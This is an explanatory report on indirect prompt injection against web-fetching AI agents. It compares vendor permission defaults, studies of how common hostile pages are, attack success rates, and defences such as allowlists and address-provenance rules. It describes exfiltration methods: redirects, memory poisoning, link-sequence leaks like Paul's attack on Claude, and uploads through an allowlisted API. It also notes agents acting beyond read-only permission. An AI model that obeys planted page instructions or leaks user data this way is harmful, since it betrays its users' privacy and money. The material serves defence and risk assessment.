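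The agent with memory exposes a gap in the rule. Meta sets its limit per session and defines a new session as one with a fresh context window. Suppose that on Monday an agent reads public web pages and saves notes, with no access to private data. On Tuesday it sorts the user's email and sends replies, without opening any web pages. If the reviewer counts the email as trusted (say, because it comes only from known colleagues), Monday's session has A and C, Tuesday's has B and C, and both pass. But if a malicious instruction from one of Monday's pages ended up in the notes, Tuesday's session loads it and has all three properties. A reviewer can close this gap by treating any note the agent wrote after reading the web as an untrustworthy input in every session that loads it.

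A heartbeat also runs on a schedule, including at night, when there may be nobody to supervise it. Meta concedes that background processes are hard to fit into the rule, because asking a person to check them can be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether another AI system could do the checking.

The agent with a shell fails the rule because it has all three properties. Its developer could move it to a machine without private data or sensitive systems, leaving only A and C, and the rule would then let it run unsupervised. Willison at first praised the rule for covering changes of state as well as data theft. He soon added a correction, writing that an agent isn't safe if it reads untrustworthy input and can change state, even without private data. Meta's diagram had marked this combination as safe. He also admitted that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. The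 exception matters here because a page owner could use a shell on an otherwise empty machine to send spam or attack other computers.

Neither check covers the agent's own mistakes. Meta's coding agent passes Meta's rule with B and C, even though it can alter production systems with little human oversight, and a mistaken command could do as much damage as an attacker's. Meta lists mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve, and describes the rule as a supplement to the older principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

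### The read-only label

People who set up agents often see fetching listed among harmless tools. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, puts its fetch tool under "Read & Search Tools", beside the tools for finding files. *Tools & Permissions*, a training course for Copilot CLI, rates the shell as high risk, fetching as medium and reading files as low. A fixed rating like this can't be right for every agent, because the danger of a fetch depends on what other tools the agent has.

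*WebFetch and WebSearch*, a guide for Claude Code users, explains the reasoning behind the label. It calls both tools "read-only from the web's perspective" because a fetch sends a GET request, the kind a browser uses to load a page, and posts no data. This is a fair description of what GET requests are for, but it leaves out the address, which the server receives and can record. It also covers only the agent's effect on the website, so a reviewer can't use the label to judge how the website's text may affect the agent.

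The "read-only" label can mislead most when an agent combines two read-only tools. An agent that can only read local files and fetch pages has the whole lethal trifecta: private data in the files, untrusted content in the pages, and page requests that can carry data out. A reviewer going through its list of tools would see none described as writing, sending or running anything.

Agents that are only supposed to read web pages can still change them. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board in 2026. Researchers told Reuters that the agents probably had permission only to read the web.

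### Default permissions in three coding agents

The documentation for three coding agents gives mixed evidence on whether vendors regard fetching as harmless. If they did, their products would fetch pages without asking but require approval for shell commands. The sources are Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's for Codex, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers GitHub's Copilot agent in VS Code.

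| Agent and date | Fetching a page | Running a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, December 2026 | No routine prompt; a second model reviews the fetch and can block it | No routine prompt; a second model reviews most commands and can block them |
| Codex on the user's computer, June 2026 | Searches OpenAI's stored index, with no live pages | Runs without asking inside a sandbox that has no network and can write only to the project and temporary folders; asks before going further |
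| Copilot in VS Code, November 2026 | Asks before contacting a new host | Runs common read-only commands without asking; asks before others |

Claude Code treats page fetches and shell commands alike. Its terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of most approval prompts. Anthropic warns that this mode does not guarantee safety. In Manual mode, the user must approve both fetches and shell commands, except for a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list or search files.

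According to the permission table in Anthropic's *Tools reference* as of September 2026, Manual mode requires approval for shell commands, fetches and web searches, but not for scheduling a recurring prompt. This is less dangerous than in OpenClaw, because the schedule belongs to one session and any fetch or command it triggers should still need approval. But a reviewer who looks only at the tools that require permission would miss the scheduling tool, which can make an agent keep returning to a page.

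Codex is stricter about the network than about local commands. OpenAI puts the same "Elevated Risk" tag on network access as on the setting that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version turns internet access off by default once the agent starts work. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows web fetches only from its cache and requires approval before Codex reaches an unfamiliar domain.

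Giving Codex full access to the computer also switches its web search from the stored index to live results by default. The user may have wanted only to stop the prompts about commands, but the agent now has an unrestricted shell and also reads text that a page owner can change at any moment. Setting search back to cached results leaves the shell unrestricted but stops search from returning live text.

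GitHub Copilot comes closest to restricting page-fetching more than shell access. Its command-line version also runs read-only shell commands automatically, but it asks before opening a web address. These defaults contradict the claim that vendors allow fetching freely while restricting the shell. Only Claude Code fetches live pages without first asking the user, and it no longer routinely asks before running commands either.

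Approval is also weaker for fetching because a single approval covers more. A user who approves a shell command sees the command, or at least its beginning, while a user who approves a host sees only its name, and its pages can change the next day. Copilot can save the approval of a host for future sessions, and Anthropic says that Claude Code can save the approval of a domain for every later session in the same code repository. If the domain is a discussion site, the approval also covers posts that other people write later.

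Microsoft's older design, Local sessions, dealt with part of this problem by having the user approve a fetch's request and response separately. Approving the request lets the agent contact the site, which could send data out. The page's text enters the context window, along with any instructions it contains, only if the user also approves the response. A user can therefore trust a site enough to contact it and still check what it returns. Microsoft plans to remove Local sessions in February 2027. In the Copilot sessions that replace them, the fetch prompt covers the host.

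Vendors' descriptions of their safeguards can also draw attention to the shell. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it called Claude Code's existing defaults "purposefully conservative" because every file write and shell command needed approval. A team that copies this description into its own policy will write rules for files and commands but may write none for web pages.

### Judging the agent by its answer

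Finally, teams underrate fetching because a hijacked agent can still do its job well. Piet and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a summary of product reviews. The agent follows an instruction hidden in one review and adds an item to the user's shopping cart. The summary may still be excellent, so a tester who grades it will not notice that the user never asked to buy anything. An error log would not show the problem either, because each call to the shop's software is valid and runs correctly.

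OpenClaw's silent heartbeats make this easier to miss, and so do Claude Code's subagents, which are separate agents that handle part of a task in their own context windows. Anthropic says that the main agent receives only a subagent's final result, not its intermediate tool calls. The software still checks those calls against the user's permission rules, but the main agent, like the user, can judge only the final result.

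Saxton avoided this mistake in his test with the fake council page by checking for side effects as well as reading the answer. The agent's permissions determine what a tester has to inspect. If the agent has private data, the tester should inspect the full address of every outgoing request. If it has memory and a schedule, the tester should compare the notes and the task list before and after the visit, then run an unrelated task in a new session, because a planted note may have no effect until then. Testing an agent with a shell requires a disposable machine, because a command could have changed almost anything the account can reach, including the logs.

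## Estimating how common hostile pages are and how often agents obey them

An administrator can work out how much damage a hostile page could do by looking up the agent's permissions. The other two factors in the product, the chance that the agent meets such a page and the chance that it obeys, are harder to estimate. Researchers published figures for both in 2026, but these can't easily be combined because studies of the web mostly count crude instructions, while tests of models mostly use strong attacks that experts selected.

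### How many pages carry instructions for AI

The most useful count comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, and the researchers checked the matches and discarded more than half. That left 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion, or about 8 per million.

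(The study's larger total of 15,387 instructions includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers queried these for known injection phrases, so the extra results show what such text looks like but not how common it is.)

The 9,676 pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, because a site owner can put the same line on every page. Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, while comments and other posts by visitors accounted for less than 2%. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, so an agent that mostly reads well-known sites should encounter these pages less often than average. But job boards and shops had raised rates even among popular sites.

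Few of the instructions were attempts to rob anyone. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the full set by apparent purpose, and counted some instructions under more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
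| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common instruction is to produce random numbers, which would spoil a scraper's data but only puzzle someone who wanted a summary. The disruption group also includes 157 more harmful instructions, on 141 pages, to run commands such as deleting files or database tables. Of the 13 attempts at theft, found on ten pages, nine targeted the developer's instructions to the model and four targeted secrets. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, they would make up less than one page per 100 million. Estimates of how common "hostile" pages are can therefore differ about a thousandfold depending on whether they include the junk and the copyright notices.

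All these counts are minimums. The search could miss unusual wording, languages other than English and text inside images, and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login. The search would also miss instructions that a site shows only to agents. Careful attackers have good reason to avoid the stock phrases, so the method is probably worst at finding their pages, which matter most.

### Attempts, trends and proven harm

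Google ran a similar search, described in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). The search used several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Software looked for known phrases, Google's Gemini model judged the intent of each match, and people checked the results. The search turned up pranks that change an assistant's tone, notes from site owners who wanted better summaries, attempts to promote a business, and traps for scrapers, including one that sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

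The malicious category, which covers theft and destruction, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. That is too little information to update the figure of 0.8 per 100,000. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little use of the stronger data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

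The security company Forcepoint reached a similar view that month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, it found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of the instructions they found, but they saw no evidence of coordination. People copying snippets from each other could also explain the reuse.

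Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam advertisement and 12 other cases in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). The advertisement, for "military" glasses, contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. Other pages were written to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal or buy running shoes. In the company's monitoring data, 28.6% of the injections were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. These are shares of the injections Unit 42 detected, so we can't use them to estimate how many ordinary pages an agent would read before encountering one.

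Unit 42 also grades severity by the attacker's intent, regardless of whether the attack could work. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database is rated "critical" even if no agent with a database ever reads it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the scam advertisement fooled an ad checker in real use.

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. In one, attackers made fake documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The other used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text presenting it as the official one. The running-shoe site reported by Unit 42 is linked to the same GitHub account as the fake library. It also appears on Zscaler's list, so adding the two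 companies' cases together would count it twice.

The cryptocurrency wallet used in the licence scam had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent sent it.

None of these reports documents a case outside testing in which an agent obeyed a planted page and lost its user's money or data. Most of the 36 incidents in Brodt and colleagues' review were also demonstrations. Real losses may have gone unreported, because a hijacked agent's requests look legitimate and a victim may never connect a strange payment with a page the agent read.

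### How often agents obey

The tests of obedience differ in what they asked agents to do and in how good the attacks were.

Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages containing instructions from their own collection, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models had no tools, so an instruction could succeed only by changing the answer. Zscaler tested 26 models on its fake library page in a sandbox, giving them a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit. It counted an attack as successful if the model made the payment.

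Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) includes two more tests. The first is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It uses 1,130 attacks that worked well across models, chosen from those that contestants had written for 28 scenarios. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. In the second test, an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios.

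*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a page could persuade browser agents to log in when the task didn't require it. An attack counted as successful if the agent entered the user's sensitive details in a form the attacker controlled.

| Test | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, closed-source models | 800 summaries | No | A changed answer | 0.6% |
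| Zscaler, 26 models | One real scam page | No | A payment | 4 models paid |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark | 1, then up to 15 | No | A harmful action | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark | 1, then up to 15 | No | A harmful action | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Yes, but only against earlier models | Following the planted instruction | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
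| Guo and colleagues, browser agents | Average across several models | It fitted the text to each page without knowing the task | Submitting sensitive data | 86% |

The 0.6% in the top row doesn't show the difference between page formats. Across all 13 models, agents obeyed 3.9% of the time when pages were reduced to plain text and 1.1% when the HTML was intact. Text extractors remove the markup that shows a model that text was hidden. On plain text, small models obeyed 8% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. Many fetch tools supply plain text, so the plain-text rates are a better guide for them. A fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, which accounts for some of the apparent resistance. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

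Zscaler's four models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its result is a share of models, so it doesn't measure how likely any one model is to obey. With the fake DeBank site, Zscaler tested whether models accepted the site as real, rather than how they acted. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake site. No model accepted it when also given the real site to compare.

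OpenAI's own tests of the GPT-5.6 models ranked them in the opposite order from Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates for indirect attacks, as of August 2026, of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna did worst of the three, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI's figures come from a later update, which may explain part of the difference.

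Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's added safeguards and in 0.5% with them. Both figures are with extended reasoning switched on. A company that builds its own browser agent on the same model without equivalent safeguards should plan around the higher figure.

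The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents across 129 scenarios. This is a big improvement, but the sample is small. If the scenarios were a random sample, seeing no successes would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The scenarios also were not a random sample of what attackers will try next year.

Anthropic has since released newer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the November system card for these models, which includes a section on prompt injection. For anyone choosing a model now, the newest card is a better starting point than the figures above, which are mainly useful for showing what to look for in it.

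### Why fixed and adaptive tests differ

A fixed test uses attacks that exist before the test begins, so it is easy to repeat and compares models fairly. It becomes less informative over time because developers train their models against known attacks, and a model can learn to resist those without resisting new ones. Anthropic dropped an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

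*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with an adaptive automated attacker, which observes how the agent behaves and changes its approach when an attack fails. It found 44 attacks that worked on agents using four web applications, and three of the attacks crossed from one application to another. This count shows that weaknesses exist, but we can't use it to estimate how often an agent would obey an ordinary hostile page.

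Anthropic's coding test falls between the two kinds. The attacker had improved itself against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better than the 0.56% suggests. Anthropic was still setting up a bounty programme for people to attack the new model directly. In other ways the test favoured the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

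That test also shows why a report needs to give more than one rate. Opus 5 obeyed planted instructions in roughly 45 of 8,000 attempts, all in 13 of the 40 scenarios, each of which was tried 200 times. When Anthropic's probes checked tool results for planted instructions, the number of scenarios with a successful attack dropped to four.

An older result shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level, so some tasks are evidently compromised quickly and others hardly ever. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

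The attack success rate per attempt is a suitable measure of risk when an agent reads a stranger's page once. If an attacker can keep trying against the same agent, the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds is a better guide.

The pages behind *LoginTrap*'s 86% success rate presented a login as the next step, which is a routine task for browser agents, and never asked for anything that looked like theft. The figure comes from a controlled setting with copied web pages, and it applies to agents that can fill in forms and hold their user's details, not to agents that can only fetch text. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a low success rate for attacks that demand obviously harmful actions will carry over to attacks that look like normal work.

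### A worked example

Suppose an agent fetches 10,000 pages a month, one page in 100,000 is hostile, and the agent obeys 1% of the hostile pages it reads. All three numbers are illustrative.

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 hostile pages a month

0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001 obeyed pages a month

That is one obeyed page every 1,000 months, or about 83 years. A company with 1,000 such agents should expect one a month.

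Both inputs to this estimate are uncertain. One in 100,000 is close to Khodayari and colleagues' count, but that count is mostly junk requests and notices to scrapers. Counting only the attempts at theft they found would make the result about a thousand times smaller, while including the pages their search missed would make it larger by an unknown amount. The 1% falls between the single-attempt rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from attacks that experts had selected. The estimate therefore assumes that mostly crude pages succeed as often as expert-selected attacks. Hostile pages aren't that sophisticated yet, though Google expects attacks to become both more common and more sophisticated.

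An agent's fetches also differ from a random sample of an archive. The fake library page targeted agents searching for that library, and their chance of encountering it was far higher than one in 100,000.

### Pages the agent revisits

Suppose the same 10,000 fetches go to 50 pages, 200 times each. The expected number of obeyed instructions is still 0.001 a month. The chance that any of the 50 pages is hostile is only 0.05%, so most users will never have a problem. But if one is hostile, the agent reads it 200 times in a month. At 1% per reading, and treating readings as independent, the chance that it obeys at least once is about 87%, and on average it obeys twice.

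The calculation also treats each page as permanently hostile or harmless, but a page's owner can reword it between visits, so the obedience rate can rise over time. Planted text also tends to stay up. Of the pages for which Khodayari and colleagues found an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

A page that the user has told the agent to follow, like Moltbook's heartbeat file, is worse still, because the agent normally obeys it. A search for phrases about ignoring previous instructions would probably have missed that file, since the user had already told the agent to follow it. The risk from such a page depends on the chance that whoever controls it turns it against the agents that read it, which none of the prevalence studies measures. Suppose, again as an illustration, that this chance is one in 1,000 per year for each page, and that an agent follows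 ten of them. The chance of a takeover is then about 1% a year, close to the 1.2% a year from 120,000 ordinary fetches in the worked example.

### Pages aimed at one user

An attacker can expose a particular agent to a hostile page by emailing the user a link, commenting on a discussion that the agent monitors, or building a page around a search the agent is likely to make. The agent's chance of meeting a hostile page then depends little on how common such pages are on the web.

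If an attacker gets ten pages in front of an agent that has a 1% chance of obeying each one, the chance that it obeys at least one is about 9.6%. That is the same risk as eight years of ordinary browsing in the worked example. The real figure could be lower, because attempts against the same agent tend to fail together. It could also be much higher, because anyone can pay for access to the same commercial model and practise on it first.

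Attacks like this would hardly show up in the prevalence studies. A page written for one company's agent adds one to a count taken over a billion pages, and a public archive may never collect it if the attacker shares the link only by email.

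## Restricting which addresses an agent may fetch

Every fetch sends an address to a web server, whose owner can record it, and brings the page's text back into the agent's context window. Most restrictions limit one of these flows much more than the other, so an administrator needs to know which one a rule mainly limits before relying on it.

### Site allowlists

An allowlist is a list of permitted sites, and the software around the model blocks requests to all other sites. The agent can therefore send information only to listed sites and receive text only from them. But the allowlist doesn't restrict what the agent and a listed site exchange, so its strength depends on who can write on those sites and who can see the requests they receive.

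In *Claude API*, a post about the launch of Anthropic's fetch tool, Willison (2025) called the tool's allowlist setting much stronger than its other protections, provided that none of the listed sites could be used to carry data out. He said meeting this condition "turns out to be a tricky proposition".

Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so if the software checks only the first address, a link that begins on a listed site can end on an attacker's. Hackread's *Study* describes such a flaw on claude.com, Anthropic's website. Researchers at Oasis Security used it to build links that began with the Claude address but led elsewhere, and Google accepted them as search advertisements. The remedy is to check every address in the redirect chain. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), its Managed Agents service, which hosts agents for developers,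 has applied its domain lists to redirected addresses since 20 October 2026.

An intruder may also take over a listed site or a neglected part of it. Lan and colleagues mention subdomain takeovers, in which an outsider gains control of an address such as old.example.com while the owner still controls the main site. Whether an entry for example.com also permits that subdomain depends on the software. The domain filter for Anthropic's API applies the entry to every subdomain, but the network settings for Managed Agents apply it to that one host and require a wildcard for the rest. Copying a list from Managed Agents to the API filter could therefore permit far more sites than intended. Anthropic also warns that look-alike letters from other alphabets can make a different domain look identical to the intended one, and recommends plain ASCII names.

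User comments are a harder problem because they can carry an attack even when the site is working as intended. Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT worked through GitHub, a site that ChatGPT trusted and where anyone can post. An administrator can sometimes allow only part of a site. Anthropic's filter, for example, accepts entries such as example.com/blog. This helps only if strangers can't post in that section.

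An agent can also leak data through a listed site that is working as its owner intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork's network allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get the agent to upload other files to that API under the attacker's account. The software let the files through because the API was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. It now suggests thinking of an allowlist as a "capability grant", since each entry permits everything the agent can do on that site.

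That list covered network traffic in general, and a tool that only loads pages can do less on a listed site. Still, some sites publish or act on data in the requested address, even if the tool sends nothing else. Before adding a site, an administrator should consider both whether its content is reliable and what an outsider could learn from the agent's visits.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also objects that people don't confine themselves to a few well-known sites. A strict list produces frequent warnings, and users learn to click through them without reading. Allowlists are therefore a poor fit for general browsing, though they can still suit an agent that needs the same 20 documentation sites every day.

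### Testing an allowlist against warnings to the model

Lan and colleagues' *Silent Egress* experiment is the most direct comparison between an allowlist and instructions telling the model to ignore web text. A user asked an agent to summarise a page containing planted instructions to send a secret from the agent's context window to an outside server. The researchers varied where they planted the instructions (the title, description, body or link text), whether they delivered the page directly or through redirects, and whether they told the agent to send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

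Data leaked in 423 runs (88.1%). The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the planted text caused the leaks. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless.

Sending the secret in pieces cut the leak rate from 99% to 77%, but it also made individual requests look less suspicious. The researchers counted the first request as containing sensitive data in 97% of the runs that sent the secret whole and in 26% of those that split it. A filter that examines each address separately is therefore weaker than one that examines the whole session.

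They then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Model tried to send the data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Delimiters marking page text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters and stricter prompt | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |

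The delimiters made no difference. The stricter prompt told the model to treat web content as data and never as commands, but it still failed in 20 of 30 runs. Adding delimiters to that prompt reduced the failures to 17, a change too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

The allowlist result is less impressive than it looks because it followed from the design. An allowlist refuses every unlisted domain, and the attacker's server used a domain that was plainly not among the four listed. The researchers didn't test an attacker who sends the data through a listed site, though they acknowledge that real attackers could.

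The result for the address filter needs even more caution. Lan and colleagues call the filter "redirect detection", but they tested it only on pages delivered without redirects, so the result doesn't show how well such a filter handles them. The filter also refused any address whose path contained certain words, and it probably succeeded because the test server's path contained one of them.

The setup favoured the attacker. The secret was directly in the context window, the system prompt did little more than explain how to call tools, and the model was qwen2.5:7b, a small open one. Lan and colleagues suggest that larger models might do worse because they follow instructions more faithfully, but they didn't test any. Claude Opus 5's 0.2% single-attempt attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is some evidence against this, although that test used different attacks.

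In the allowlist row, the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, a result that doesn't depend on the choice of domain. The list blocked the data but didn't make the model any less likely to follow the page's instructions. If that agent had also been able to send email, the page could have included an instruction to email the secret instead.

### Anthropic's rule on where an address comes from

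Anthropic's fetch tool restricts addresses without using a list of sites. It accepts an address only if it has already appeared in certain parts of the conversation, such as the user's message or a search result. This limits data leaks, because a hijacked model can't add private data to an attacker's address and open it. It does little to limit what the agent reads, since the agent can still open any page that a search turns up.

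How well the rule works depends on which text can supply permitted addresses. If an application pastes outside text into the user's message, the writer of an email or a support ticket can supply one. According to Anthropic's documentation at the tool's launch in September 2025, the tool also accepted addresses from pages it had fetched earlier. This lets an agent follow links from one article to the next during research, but it also lets a page's owner add to the addresses the agent may fetch.

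In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how to exploit this in the Claude app. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that Paul built a site whose pages gave the agent sets of links and persuaded it to follow them in an order that spelled out private details. The software allowed each address because it had appeared in a fetched page, and the site's log recorded the agent's choices. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which were available to the agent because the app keeps memories of past conversations. The site showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetcher.

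This kind of leak is slow. If a page offers one link for each letter, each fetch reveals one letter, so a ten-letter surname takes ten fetches. An agent that could write its own addresses could send a couple of hundred characters in one fetch, since Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. An agent that chooses among *N* addresses on each of *n* fetches can reveal about *n* × log₂*N* bits through its choices, so limiting the number of fetches limits how much can leak. Developers can set such a limit in Anthropic's API, but there is none by default.

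Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. It then fixed the problem by stopping the tool from opening links that appear in pages the tool has fetched.

### The Claude app and the API now differ

Willison's account of the fix concerns the Claude app. Anthropic's developer products still accept links from fetched pages, according to the API documentation as of August 2026 and the October release notes for Managed Agents:

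| Product | Address in the user's message | Address in a search result | Link in a page fetched earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app, since July 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Claude API, August 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Managed Agents, since 7 October 2026 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The July fix does not cover the API. No one has reported repeating Paul's attack there, but the rule permits the same sequence of fetches. Anthropic warns API users that some risk of data theft remains, and advises those worried about it to cap the number of fetches or restrict the tool to known safe domains.

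According to its June 2026 documentation, the API accepted addresses returned by tools that run on the developer's own systems. If one of those tools reads email, anyone who can email the user can supply an address. Managed Agents is stricter and refuses addresses that appear only in attached documents, the system prompt or the output of other tools.

Since October 2026, administrators of these products can turn off fetching for a whole organisation or set lists of allowed or blocked domains. In Managed Agents, an environment with limited networking now applies its list of allowed hosts to fetching and searching as well as to programs in the agent's sandbox. An empty list blocks both fetching and searching. Adding a site for the agent to read also lets the sandbox programs connect to it.

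In the Claude app, the control is coarser. Anthropic's help page *Enabling and using web search* (May 2026) explains that turning on web search also turns on fetching. On team and enterprise plans, an owner must first enable search for the workspace. An owner who means to allow only searches therefore also gives members a tool that opens full pages.

### OpenAI's public-index rule

In January 2026, OpenAI described a different test for ChatGPT and its agents. It checks whether an address was already public before the agent wanted it:

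1. A crawler scans public web pages, as a search engine's does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens the page or loads the image.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

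The rule assumes that a web address that already existed independently of any conversation is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If a hijacked agent adds the user's email address to the end of a known web address, the crawler has almost certainly never seen the result. A forwarding link containing private data would fail the test even on a famous, respectable domain, so the rule avoids the weakness that redirects create in a simple allowlist.

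OpenAI's rule gives a page owner less freedom than Anthropic's API rule does. A hostile page can't invent links for one visitor and have the agent follow them automatically, because the crawler must have recorded each link beforehand. But the owner can assign a recorded page to each letter and digit in advance, and Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that anyone with a large website probably already has enough recorded pages to do this. The agent's choice of which pages to fetch would then leak data, much as it did in Paul's attack. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this.

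Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would interfere with spelling out a word that repeats a letter, though some leakage would remain. He had not tested whether OpenAI already does either.

He also doubts that every OpenAI product will apply the rule. He first reported this kind of leak to the company in early 2023. OpenAI added a check that December, but he later found ways around it and places where it was missing, including the Mac and iPhone apps. An administrator should therefore confirm that the rule covers the product in use.

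The fourth step also has a weakness, because it relies on the user to read the warning. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the 93% doesn't measure carelessness, but it gives little reason to expect a user in the middle of a task to examine a long web address. Telling the agent to find another source is safer, though it leaves the agent unable to read some pages.

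OpenAI states that the rule covers only leaks through the address. It doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. If the crawler has recorded a hostile page's address, the agent opens the page without any warning.

This matters for remote control because someone sending new orders through a fixed page never needs the agent to open a new address. The rule would allow an agent to return to Moltbook's heartbeat file every four hours once the crawler had recorded the file's address. Anthropic's rule would also allow this if the user had supplied the address. Of the restrictions discussed so far, only an allowlist that leaves out the site would block these visits.

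### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a much stricter setting, called Lockdown Mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports its rollout to free and paid personal accounts and to self-serve business accounts, which began in June 2026. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists these restrictions:

- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date or missing.
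- Deep research, which runs long web investigations, and agent mode are off.
- ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary replies.
- It can't download files for analysis, though it can work on files that the user uploads.
- Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

Using stored copies of pages limits outgoing data more tightly than either vendor's address rule. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live browsing request leaves the company's own network. A page owner therefore cannot use server logs to see which addresses the agent chose, even if every address was already public. Stored copies also delay new instructions to the agent, as they do in Codex.

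OpenAI says that a hostile instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's behaviour or make its answer wrong. Memory still works as before, so such an instruction might also lead ChatGPT to save a false note.

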